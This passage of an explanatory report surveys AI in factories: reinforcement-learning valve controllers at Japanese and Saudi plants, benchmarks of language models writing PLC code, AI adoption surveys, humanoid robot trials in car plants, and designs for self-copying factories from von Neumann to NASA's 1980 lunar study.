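This is good evidence that a learned model can set valves in a working plant for years. However, all the figures come from the seller and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's report. The accounts also differ on how much attention the model needs. In 2023 Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but its later account describes a new, more stable version starting in April 2022, after such a shutdown. The model sets two valves in a process that was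 already highly automated, and people chose its goals. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, considers reward design the key to the method and credits the model's reliability to the process knowledge that went into it.

### Which "AI-run" plants give evidence

ENEOS, an oil company in the same group, has since gone further at its Kawasaki refinery, with a different system that it developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. AI has run a butadiene unit there since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). ENEOS (2024) announced that AI had also run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024, monitoring 930 sensors and adjusting 13 valves at once.

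Yokogawa installed several cooperating reinforcement learning controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). They control the unit that uses liquid amine to absorb acidic gases from natural gas. A smaller study, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), trained a controller for a factory's air compressors but tested it only on recorded data.

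| Site | What the model sets | Length of run | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, butadiene column | 2 valves | since January 2022 | 40% less steam for level control | operators setting valves by hand |
| Kawasaki, crude oil unit | 13 valves | since January 2024 | more stable and efficient, no figures | manual operation |
| Fadhili, gas treatment | the core process of the unit | announced in October 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | not stated; evaluation unfinished |
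| Darmstadt, heating network | 4 heating units | 3 days | higher cost, cooler water | rule-based program |
| Factory air compressors | the compressors' output | recorded data only | about 4% less energy on one sample day | installed controller |

An announcement of this kind is useful if it specifies what the model controls, how long it ran, what it replaced and how often people had to intervene. Only the Yokkaichi reports cover all four. Most claims about "AI-run" or dark factories cover none. Xiaomi's claim of 100% automation of "key" processes, for example, doesn't distinguish learned models from fixed programs. The BCG Henderson Institute bases its optimism about lights-out factories on its own research and experience, without published data.

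### AI that writes the programs

A language model that could write reliable PLC code would remove some of the human work that fixed programs need. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 small programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a correct program after every scan (one cycle of the PLC). Across four ways of using the models, 84% of the programs compiled, meaning they were valid code, but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote code directly, without extra checks, they succeeded on 87% of tasks that needed up to 20 lines and 49% of those that needed more than 80. A program for a whole production line can have many thousands of lines.

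Some errors did not show in the final outputs. In one task, the program had to store four bits in a row and move each along one place at every step, much as a controller might track parts on a conveyor. The program written by GPT-4o, an older model, overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new value spread to all four places at once. A reset soon cleared the row, so the final outputs were still right. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of 157 such failures. The success rate rose from 75% to 83% when a model wrote several versions, repaired the ones that failed to compile and chose between them with its own tests.

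Correct code can still fail if it is based on wrong assumptions about the machinery. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested control programs on a simulated plant, with 100 tasks under 473 sets of conditions. In a typical failure, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift, but the gripper is slow and the lift goes up without the part. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases and 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. It broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard motion-control runs and 32% of the hard runs that involved moving parts.

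Checking the code before the test gave no consistent improvement. One program passed its checks but never released a part, because it waited for confirmation that the part had arrived, which the plant could give only after the release. The model had written the same mistake into both the program and the checks.

These results probably understate what AI can now do. Each model in the main comparison had one attempt per program and could not test its code on the simulated plant, and stronger models have appeared since. Human engineers can use software from Siemens, Mitsubishi and others to test a control program on simulated equipment before connecting it to real machines. An AI agent with the same software could find the slow gripper, as long as the simulation included it.

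Other researchers want language models to run the plant as well. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that issue control commands in response to events from a digital twin, a simulated copy kept in step with the real equipment. Extra training on control tasks made the commands more accurate. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents work out how to recover from a fault and test the plan before it is carried out.

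The tests for such agents are still basic. Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, found no standard test and built one in which agents rearrange simulated stacks of blocks. *little m* (2026) introduces 50 process-control problems but scores the mathematical model an agent writes, not the model's effect on a plant. No one seems to have published results yet from using a language model in a working plant like the one at Yokkaichi.

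### What the surveys count

Official surveys show how many firms use AI, but they cover much more than control. The most detailed for factories is a compulsory US Census Bureau survey for 2021. It asked about AI in six activities (production scheduling and monitoring, quality control, maintenance, safety and environmental compliance, logistics, and sales forecasting) and about technologies such as machine vision and self-driving vehicles. According to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 22.8% of about 28,500 plants reported any use, or about 8% when weighted by how heavily plants relied on AI. Counting only the technologies, 13% of plants used AI, or 2.3% when weighted. By contrast, nearly 65% used predictive analytics, meaning statistical forecasts that do not learn by themselves.

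More recent figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 1.2 million businesses of all kinds. Until autumn 2025 the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. In November it began asking about AI use in any business function. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, found that 10% of firms reported using AI in September and 17.3% in November. Much of that jump must come from the change in wording. The share was 19.8% in early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

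*AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), an article on an analysis by the software company Digit, puts AI use among manufacturers at 13.9% in February 2026, up from 1.8% in September 2023. That is nearly an eightfold rise, despite the article's title, but the earlier figure came from the narrower question. The survey's special set of AI questions, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, went into more detail, though only about 10% of businesses responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms with AI used it most in sales and marketing (52%) and that production was among the functions where they used it least.

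In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Of the manufacturers that used AI in 2024, 26.2% used it in production processes, slightly fewer than used it for marketing and sales, according to Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*. If manufacturers were as likely to use AI as other firms, about 3.5% of them used it in production that year, including for inspection and failure prediction. These surveys don't measure how many factories let a learned model set a machine or a valve without a person approving each change, so that share is unknown, but it is probably well below 3.5%.

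### Early losses

Adopting AI seems to make many plants less productive at first. Using the 2021 survey, McElheran and colleagues compared plants with similar size, equipment and management, and found productivity 1.33 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use. That comparison could understate the loss if better-run plants adopt AI first. So they also estimated the effect indirectly, using whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Expertise should make adoption easier without otherwise affecting output.

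This second estimate was far larger, a fall of 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, or about 45%. It is hard to believe as a typical effect, because it reflects only the plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. It would also be wrong if such expertise affected productivity in other ways. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because plants that adopted AI also built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that they were reorganising production. Older plants lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from dropping established routines such as tracking production targets.

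Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster in revenue, employment and output per worker over the next four years. The early loss from adopting AI was also smaller in continuous-flow plants, which make a few products in large volumes. Learned controllers have moved into regular production at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili, which are plants of this kind.

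## Trials of general-purpose robots in factories

The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki set valves, and the product moves through pipes. A plant that makes solid objects also needs something to pick them up, and so far that has been a person or a robot arm programmed for one job. Developers of general-purpose robots want one machine that can learn many jobs and work in places built for people. Most of the general-purpose robots on trial in factories are humanoids, which have two arms and roughly human proportions. Vision-language-action models increasingly control their movements. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, models of this kind kept reaching for the old positions of objects that had been moved.

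### How a vision-language-action model drives a robot

When a robot is told to "put the bracket in the left tray", its model receives the instruction along with the latest camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints. The model divides each image into small squares and converts every square and word into a list of numbers. A large neural network, usually trained beforehand on pictures and text from the internet, combines these lists. The earlier training helps the robot find kinds of bracket or tray that never appeared in the robot's own training data. The last part of the network outputs target positions for every joint over the next second or so. Motor controllers move the joints to these positions, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

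If half the recorded movements pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, a network trained to output the average will steer straight into it. The model π0, made by the Californian company Physical Intelligence, avoids this by starting from random noise. In training, engineers mix a recorded movement *a*, 50 steps long, with noise *ε* of the same size to get *x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* is between 0 and 1. From *x*, *τ* and the camera images, the network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To move the robot, the model starts with fresh noise, predicts this direction and goes a tenth of the way along it, ten times over. Depending on the noise, the result is a path to the left or to the right, and rarely one through the middle.

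Longer jobs also need a plan. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, splits the work between two models (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A planning model breaks the job into steps, sends each step to the action model and tracks progress until the job is done. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner now assesses success from live video instead of still pictures, so it can detect a spill as it happens.

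A person usually teaches a robot a new task by steering it through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and the model trains further on the recordings. DeepMind's smaller model, which runs on the robot's own computer, typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot. Google DeepMind (2026) evaluated that model mainly on tasks done standing still, and its safety assessment doesn't cover whole-body movement. A robot needs much more data to do a task all day than to do it at all. The single packaging job at Siemens's Erlangen factory took 2,535 recordings.

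Part of the reason is that errors compound. If the hand drifts a centimetre from the recorded paths, the camera image no longer resembles the training images, and the next movement may be worse. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that a robot which imitates recordings with an error rate of *ε* per step can make up to about *εT*² errors over *T* steps, because one mistake can spoil all the steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to about ten errors over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Engineers therefore let the robot drift, record how a person recovers, and train it again. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how DeepMind also uses the language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulated practice trials from one filmed scene.

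### Laboratory results in 2026

DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. Its success rates varied widely by task, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The tests used Apollo, a humanoid made by the Texan company Apptronik, and Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
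| Apollo, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | using a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo, Inspire hand | picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | general picking and placing | 74.2% |

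The two light-bulb results show that the hard part is lining up the threads. A bulb being unscrewed follows its own thread, but a bulb being screwed in has to meet the socket's thread at the right angle, which a person does mostly by feel. Simple grippers did better overall than hands with fingers, though on different tasks. Utomo (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2* that grippers scored 89.6% at inserting objects, and quotes DeepMind's comment that manipulation with several fingers "remains challenging".

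The next version followed just over three months later. In lab tests on over 200 tasks, Gemini Robotics 2.5 had success rates 30 to 100% higher than its predecessors and worked 20 to 30% faster, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). These are presumably relative gains, so a task with 40% success would rise to between 52 and 80%. The range can't apply to every task in the table, because unscrewing a bulb, at 92%, could not improve by 30%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* credits the new model with "human-level dexterity" but gives no figures for it. In July, Parada, who heads DeepMind's robotics work, still described human-level dexterity as a goal.

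General language models can also control robots. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them direct a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that each model wrote and ran code to steer the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save notes for later. The scored attempts then took place in rooms with a different layout and lighting.

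The robots' walking and planning were good enough, but grasping was their weak point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the best of the nine models, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. All nine steered the robot through a warehouse without moving a package, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put five dishes in the rack. Every robot that got a box onto a shelf pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

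GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* attributes the lead to tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Astra struggled to insert tubes into a rack, which the specialised models did better. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move.

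Language models are also slow. The company Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with physical arms, and the median attempt took 16.6 minutes. Without changing the model, Robocurve then let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. The time fell to 4 minutes, successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the cost of computing fell from about 164 dollars to 13. That is still 80 seconds and more than four dollars per bottle, for a job that takes a person a few seconds.

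### Trials on production lines

The best-documented trial of a humanoid robot in a car plant took place at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, made by the Californian company Figure, worked there for most of a year, ending in 2025. Its only task was to take sheet-metal parts from a rack and set them in a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. It had to place each part to within about 5 millimetres. BMW and Figure reported that it worked more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, which went into some 30,000 cars.

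Those totals come to 72 parts an hour. Figure's target was three parts in every 84-second cycle, or 129 an hour, so the robot averaged about 56% of that pace. Slow early months, stoppages or waiting for the line could explain the gap, but neither company gave a breakdown. Figure also aimed for the robot to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift and to need no human interventions, but it did not publish how often the robot met either target. At the average pace, a robot could misplace seven of the 720 parts in a ten-hour shift and still just meet the 99% target. The forearm broke down more than any other part of the robot, and people repaired it.

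Apptronik's Apollo 2 worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took loose metal brackets out of bins and set them in trays in the order each car would need them. People still do this unpacking and sorting, called kitting, at most highly automated car plants. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that DeepMind's planning model ran the workflow, that Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and that the project is still a proof of concept. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that the models improved markedly within a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved from the lab to the factory.

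The reports leave out several things that a plant manager would ask about:

- how many brackets the robots handled, and over how many hours
- how fast they worked compared with a person
- whether 96% refers to single brackets or to complete trays, before or after the robot's own corrections
- how often people stepped in

The precision of the success rate depends on how many brackets the robots placed. If they placed 48 out of 50 correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to above 99%. If they placed 4,800 out of 5,000 correctly, it would be within about half a point of 96%. Infobae reports that the robots could correct deviations on their own, but that doesn't rule out human help. Whether people helped matters in any robot demonstration. Epoch AI, a research group, excludes the large majority of deployed industrial robots from its assessment of autonomous robots because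 they follow scripts or a person controls them remotely.

Other trials have produced fewer numbers, and most of them are plans.

| Robot | Plant | Task | Stage | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, Spartanburg | loading sheet metal | ended in 2025 | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours |
| Apollo 2 | Mercedes-Benz, Kecskemét and Sindelfingen | sorting brackets | proof of concept, November 2026 | 96% success |
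| HMND 01 | Siemens, Erlangen | moving boxes | proof of concept, announced in January 2026 | 60 boxes an hour, over 90% success |
| AEON | BMW, Leipzig | battery assembly and making parts | pilot planned from summer 2026 | none |
| Atlas | Hyundai, Georgia | sorting parts | regular use planned from 2028 | none |
| Calvin | Renault, Douai | carrying tyres | early use, with some 350 robots planned | none |
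| Optimus | Tesla | basic tasks | in development, January 2026 | none |

A robot hardly needs to walk on a flat factory floor. AEON, made by the measurement-technology company Hexagon, has wheels on its feet, and Siemens tried a wheeled version of HMND 01, whose British maker, Humanoid, also builds a two-legged one. Calvin, made by the French powered-exoskeleton company Wandercraft, grips tyres without fingers. Renault bought a stake in Wandercraft in 2025. Hyundai has let a television crew film Atlas, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, sorting roof racks in Georgia, but does not expect the robot to assemble components before 2030.

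Tesla's forecasts have slipped the most. In June 2024 Musk expected more than a thousand Optimus robots to be working at Tesla in 2025. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way. Managers at the Chinese company UBTech told the Financial Times early in 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in some jobs, such as stacking boxes.

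The reason to buy a general-purpose robot is that it can switch jobs cheaply. A programmed arm with a camera could load sheet metal or pick loose brackets, and many already do. The Spartanburg trial is good evidence that a humanoid can last through more than a thousand hours of factory work, but the robot did only one job, so the trial could not test switching. The test at Mercedes-Benz comes closer, since the mix of brackets changed from car to car. But nobody has yet published a trial that reports how many hours of engineering it took for one robot to learn a second and third job in the same plant.

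### What 96% means on a production line

If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket separately and failures occur at random, a kit of ten brackets would be right 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). At the Spartanburg robot's pace of 72 parts an hour, there would be about three failures an hour.

The robot would need a success rate of about 99.8% to fail only once in an eight-hour shift, or 576 parts. It would need about 99.998% to run for a 30-day month without a failure, as FANUC's machining cells can, because it would handle almost 52,000 parts in that time. Going from 96% to one failure per shift means cutting the failure rate by a factor of 23, and reaching one per month means cutting it by a factor of about 2,000. If engineers could halve the failure rate every six months, which is only an assumption, they would reach one failure per shift in a little over two years and one per month in about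 five and a half.

A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again can manage with a much lower success rate per attempt. If it fails at 4% of attempts, detects a share *d* of those failures, and retries each time it detects one, the share of parts that end up wrong is 0.04(1 − *d*)/(1 − 0.04*d*). If *d* is 0.9, that is 0.4%, or between two and three parts per shift. If *d* is 0.96, it is about one part per shift. The planner's ability to judge success from video could therefore be as valuable as better fingers. The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but a robot that fails to pick up a bracket wedged under another one will probably fail again. And if the 96% at Mercedes-Benz already includes the robot's own corrections, that figure already reflects much of this gain.

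A robot that fails 4% of the time can still be useful if people are nearby. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, three failures an hour take up six minutes per robot, so one person could look after about ten robots. That would remove most of the labour from sorting brackets, provided that someone spots every failure before the tray leaves. A tray that reaches final assembly with a bracket missing can hold up the whole line.

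Robots that work near people also have to avoid hitting them. DeepMind reports that a check on the robot's reasoning during movement raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 43% when people were nearby. But Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its reactions, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. A plant that depended on it would stop if the connection failed.

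### Is dexterity a software problem?

Researchers disagree about how soon robots will reach such success rates on the full range of work that people do by hand. One view is that today's arms and grippers are already good enough and lack only the intelligence to control them. Karol Hausman, who heads Physical Intelligence, has argued this, pointing out that more than a decade ago people could tidy a room by steering fairly crude robots by remote control. On this view, if a person can do a job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware can do it, and a model with enough recordings should be able to learn it.

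In 2025 Benjie Holson, a former Google roboticist, published a list of household challenges for humanoids, including some he chose because they seemed to need a sense of force, such as turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Within months, Physical Intelligence had robots doing several of them with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do, and that more video demonstrations were apparently all it took. The company's own average success rate on these challenges was 52%, though, so its robots were still far from dependable.

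Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot and now works at the warehouse-robot company Robust AI, is the best-known sceptic. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* reposts an article by Samuel Greengard that quotes Brooks as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." In a 2025 essay, Brooks argued that the hard problem is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, and people with numbed fingertips fumble simple tasks such as striking a match. Videos of people working don't record touch, so Brooks doubts that robots can learn dexterity from them. He expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036.

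The 2026 tests support part of this argument. Language models did best at tasks that depended on knowledge and planning, and worst at grasping, as Brooks would have predicted. But they also improved quickly, and Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that researchers disagree about how far the improvement will go. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks such models are too slow to react to sudden changes and too big to run on board a robot. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* also lists delay and unreliability as current limits, but says engineers can probably overcome both.

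Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the obstacle is a shortage of data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model, and no comparable body of data exists for robot movement. Developers are generating more data in simulation and pooling recordings from many kinds of robot. They have also started to use touch data. Infobae describes training that draws on 5,000 hours of manipulation with touch data, about two and a half years of one person's working time. Simulated trials are much cheaper, but simulators are least accurate for soft materials and sliding contact, which the hard tasks involve.

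DeepMind's researchers make more cautious claims than those on its product page. UA.News reports that Kanishka Rao, a director there, told Ars Technica that closing the remaining 4% gap at Mercedes-Benz would be difficult. Parada added that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Rao said that true dexterity is still a long way off and that robots learn far less efficiently than people. Since DeepMind wants robot makers to buy its models, these admissions deserve more weight than the claim of human-level dexterity. Brooks has a commercial interest too, because Robust AI sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for warehouse work.

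Brooks's forecast about hands could hold until 2036 even as robots take over most of the repetitive handling in factories. A factory can do without a sense of touch in the robot's fingers by putting force sensors in the fixture, as the soldering cell in Pohang does. It can also redesign the part or choose a gripper that suits it.

Maintenance allows fewer shortcuts. A technician replacing a worn bearing works in a cramped space, on bolts that may have seized, and often has to feel whether the new part is seated properly. No fixture holds the parts in place, and the same repair may come up only a few times a year, so nobody has hundreds of recordings of it. A robot would have to rely on general skill, which Parada says developers trade against accuracy. None of the trials in car plants had a robot repair a machine.

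## Designs and prototypes of machines that copy themselves

A factory that copied itself would need robots that can repair machines and build new ones, which is more than any robot did in the car plant trials. Most designs for self-copying factories assume such robots. Their designers instead studied whether a set of machines can make everything it consists of.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Two old arguments say that no machine can copy itself. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line makes cars but cars never make an assembly line. The other is that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann answered both with a machine that has four parts:

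- a constructor, which builds any machine *X* when it receives the instructions for *X*, written φ(*X*)
- a copier, which duplicates any instructions without acting on them
- a controller, which starts the other two in the right order
- the instructions themselves

Call the constructor, copier and controller together *D*. The whole machine is then *D* plus φ(*D*), and it copies itself in three steps:

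1. The constructor follows φ(*D*) and builds a second *D*, which has no instructions yet.
2. The copier duplicates φ(*D*).
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the second *D* and switches it on.

The machine uses its instructions twice, first as orders to follow and then as a text to copy. φ(*D*) therefore never has to describe itself, which avoids the endless regress. Living cells work in a similar way, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann presented his scheme in a 1948 lecture, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

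The scheme can also make a useful product. If the instructions describe *D* and some other machine *F*, each cycle produces both. *Artificial life* (Gershenson and Čejková, 2021) calls such a system a "maker-replicator", and it is the kind that matters for industry.

Von Neumann described this machine only informally, as a device floating in a "sea" of spare parts that picks out the ones it needs. For a mathematical proof he used an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states that change according to the states of its neighbours. He showed that a pattern of squares could compute, build other patterns and copy itself. The proof removes the logical objection to self-copying machines. It does not cover wear or energy, and as NASA points out, the informal version relies on a supply of fairly complex ready-made parts.

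Computers have since made the copier trivial, but the constructor is still hard to build. NASA's team estimated that describing its whole lunar factory, including maps of the site, would take 272 gigabits (34 gigabytes), which now fits on a cheap memory card.

### A factory for the Moon

The most detailed design for a self-copying factory still comes from NASA's 1980 summer study, in which 18 university teachers and 15 NASA engineers worked for ten weeks. They proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. It would unpack itself within a year, then make 100 tonnes of its own components each working year.

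Mining robots would scrape up soil and tip it into hoppers. A chemical plant would separate out iron, aluminium, silicon and other elements, mainly by dissolving the soil in hydrofluoric acid. A casting robot would make plaster moulds for molten metal, and a laser would finish the one part in ten that needed more work. Other robots would assemble the parts into machines and install them at the factory's edge, so the factory would grow outwards from a disc 120 metres across.

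| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | help mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | melt soil into a basalt floor with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | dig, haul and return waste | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | extract elements from soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | cast and cut parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | build, move and mend machines | 6.1–7.2 |
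| Computer | control the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | generate electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The lower total can't include a chip plant, because it includes only 137 kg for all parts fabrication, while Freitas and Merkle estimate that the chip plant alone would weigh 7 tonnes.

The team chose the seed's 100-tonne mass and one-year copying time rather than deriving them from the design. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could land, it fell within the range of earlier estimates, and NASA's administrator had already used the figure in speeches. The engineers then checked whether the machines could keep up with a one-year cycle. For example, they assumed the seed had a million parts weighing 100 grams each, so the casting robot would have to make a mould every 30 seconds. They thought this was feasible because most parts would be simple.

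If each factory builds one copy per working year, one seed becomes 1,024 factories after 11 working years, one for unpacking and ten for doubling. In the report's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because the solar cells produce nothing during the two-week lunar night, so the whole process would take 22 calendar years.

The report also gives a faster schedule, in which all existing factories work together on the next one. The second factory then takes a year, the third half a year and the fourth a third of a year, so reaching *N* factories takes about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N* years. This sum is close to ln *N* + 0.58, so the number of factories grows by a factor of about 2.7 each working year instead of 2. After ten working years, over 12,000 factories would produce 1.2 million tonnes a year. But the thousandth factory would take less than nine hours to build,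 and the schedule leaves out the time that castings need to cool and robots need to fit them together.

### How the team estimated closure

The engineers treated materials, parts and energy separately. For energy, they relied on the solar canopy. For materials, they began with the elements the structures and electronics required, added the chemicals needed to extract those elements, then the chemicals needed to make those chemicals, and so on until the list stopped growing. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, lists 18 elements, 12 types of mineral and 11 further chemicals for the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF).

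The team then calculated how much soil the factory must process. If an element makes up a share *O* of the product and a share *I* of the soil, and the plant recovers a share *E* of it, each kilogram of product requires *O*/(*EI*) kilograms of soil. The element that requires the most soil sets the total, because the plant can extract the others from the same soil. A factory built from the 84 elements that US industry uses would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of product, compared with 45 kg for the 18-element design.

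All the mixtures the team examined reached 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram. Rare elements dominate the last tenth, so supplying it took between several times and a thousand times as much digging. Hydrogen was the tightest constraint in the lunar design. The factory could extract about 200 kg from 4,000 tonnes of soil a year, and the team budgeted all of it, including 5% for losses. A serious leak could have stopped the factory from copying itself.

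Parts closure has much weaker support. Testing it properly would mean listing every screw, spring and gear in the seed and showing that the factory could make enough of each within a year. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, estimates that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. The summer study had about 13,000 working hours for all its subjects.

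The team made a plausibility argument instead. It took a list of common machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and argued that four processes could make them all: plaster casting, laser machining, depositing metal vapour, and drawing molten rock into fibres. The list includes bushings (plain sleeves in which a shaft turns) but no ball bearings. The balls in a good bearing are round to within a thousandth of a millimetre, while plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre. The team also guessed that the seed, which would have to include robots, lasers, a chemical plant and a chip plant, would contain only about a thousand kinds of part.

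The team aimed for 100% closure, meaning the factory would supply all its own materials, parts and energy. The closure figures of 90 to 96% often linked to the design come from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. The team did not insist on full closure, though. It suggested that importing 5 to 10% of a factory's mass might be cheaper, and it accepted that people on Earth might control the machines.

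The fabrication appendix predicted that the necessary automation could be ready within 10 to 20 years, or by about 2001, given enough money and staff. Nobody has built such a factory, but the programme was never funded, so this is not a fair test of the forecast.

### Closure by mass flatters a design

If a machine consists of one 96 kg casting and 99 small parts that together weigh 4 kg, a factory that can make only the casting has 96% closure by mass and 1% by number of parts. In real machines, the vitamin parts, which the factory can't make itself, are mostly small.

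Even a small gap in closure leads to large imports as factories multiply. A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure has to import 4 tonnes for each copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies require 4,092 tonnes of imports, about 41 times the mass of the original factory.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy (tonnes) | Imports for ten doublings (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10,230 |
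| 96% | 4 | 4,092 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,023 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

These totals leave out replacement parts. If the imported parts last ten years on average, 1,024 factories with 96% closure would need to import about 410 tonnes of replacements a year.

Importing parts can still be worthwhile, since every tonne sent from Earth would yield 25 tonnes of factory. But the factories would need more parts from Earth with each doubling, and growth would stop if the shipments stopped.

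Shipments from Earth stay level only if the imported share of each copy's mass halves with each doubling. If the first 100-tonne copy needs 4% of its mass from Earth, the next two need 2% each and the next four 1% each, then every doubling takes 4 tonnes of imports. Ten doublings take 40 tonnes, compared with 4,092 if the share stayed at 4%. How fast a system reduces its imported share therefore matters more than its initial closure.

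### What people have built

Inventors built simple physical copiers in the 1950s. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden pieces that stayed separate when he shook them in a tray. If he added a pair already hooked together, the loose pieces began to hook together in the same way. Penrose did not have to join the copies by hand, but he had cut each piece to the required shape.

Later prototypes used robots as the parts. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* on robots made of 10 cm cubes. Each cube had a motor that let its two halves swivel, magnets to grip its neighbours and a small computer. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes at fixed supply points and stacked them into a second tower, which helped to finish itself. Copying took about two and a half minutes, and the new tower could make copies in turn.

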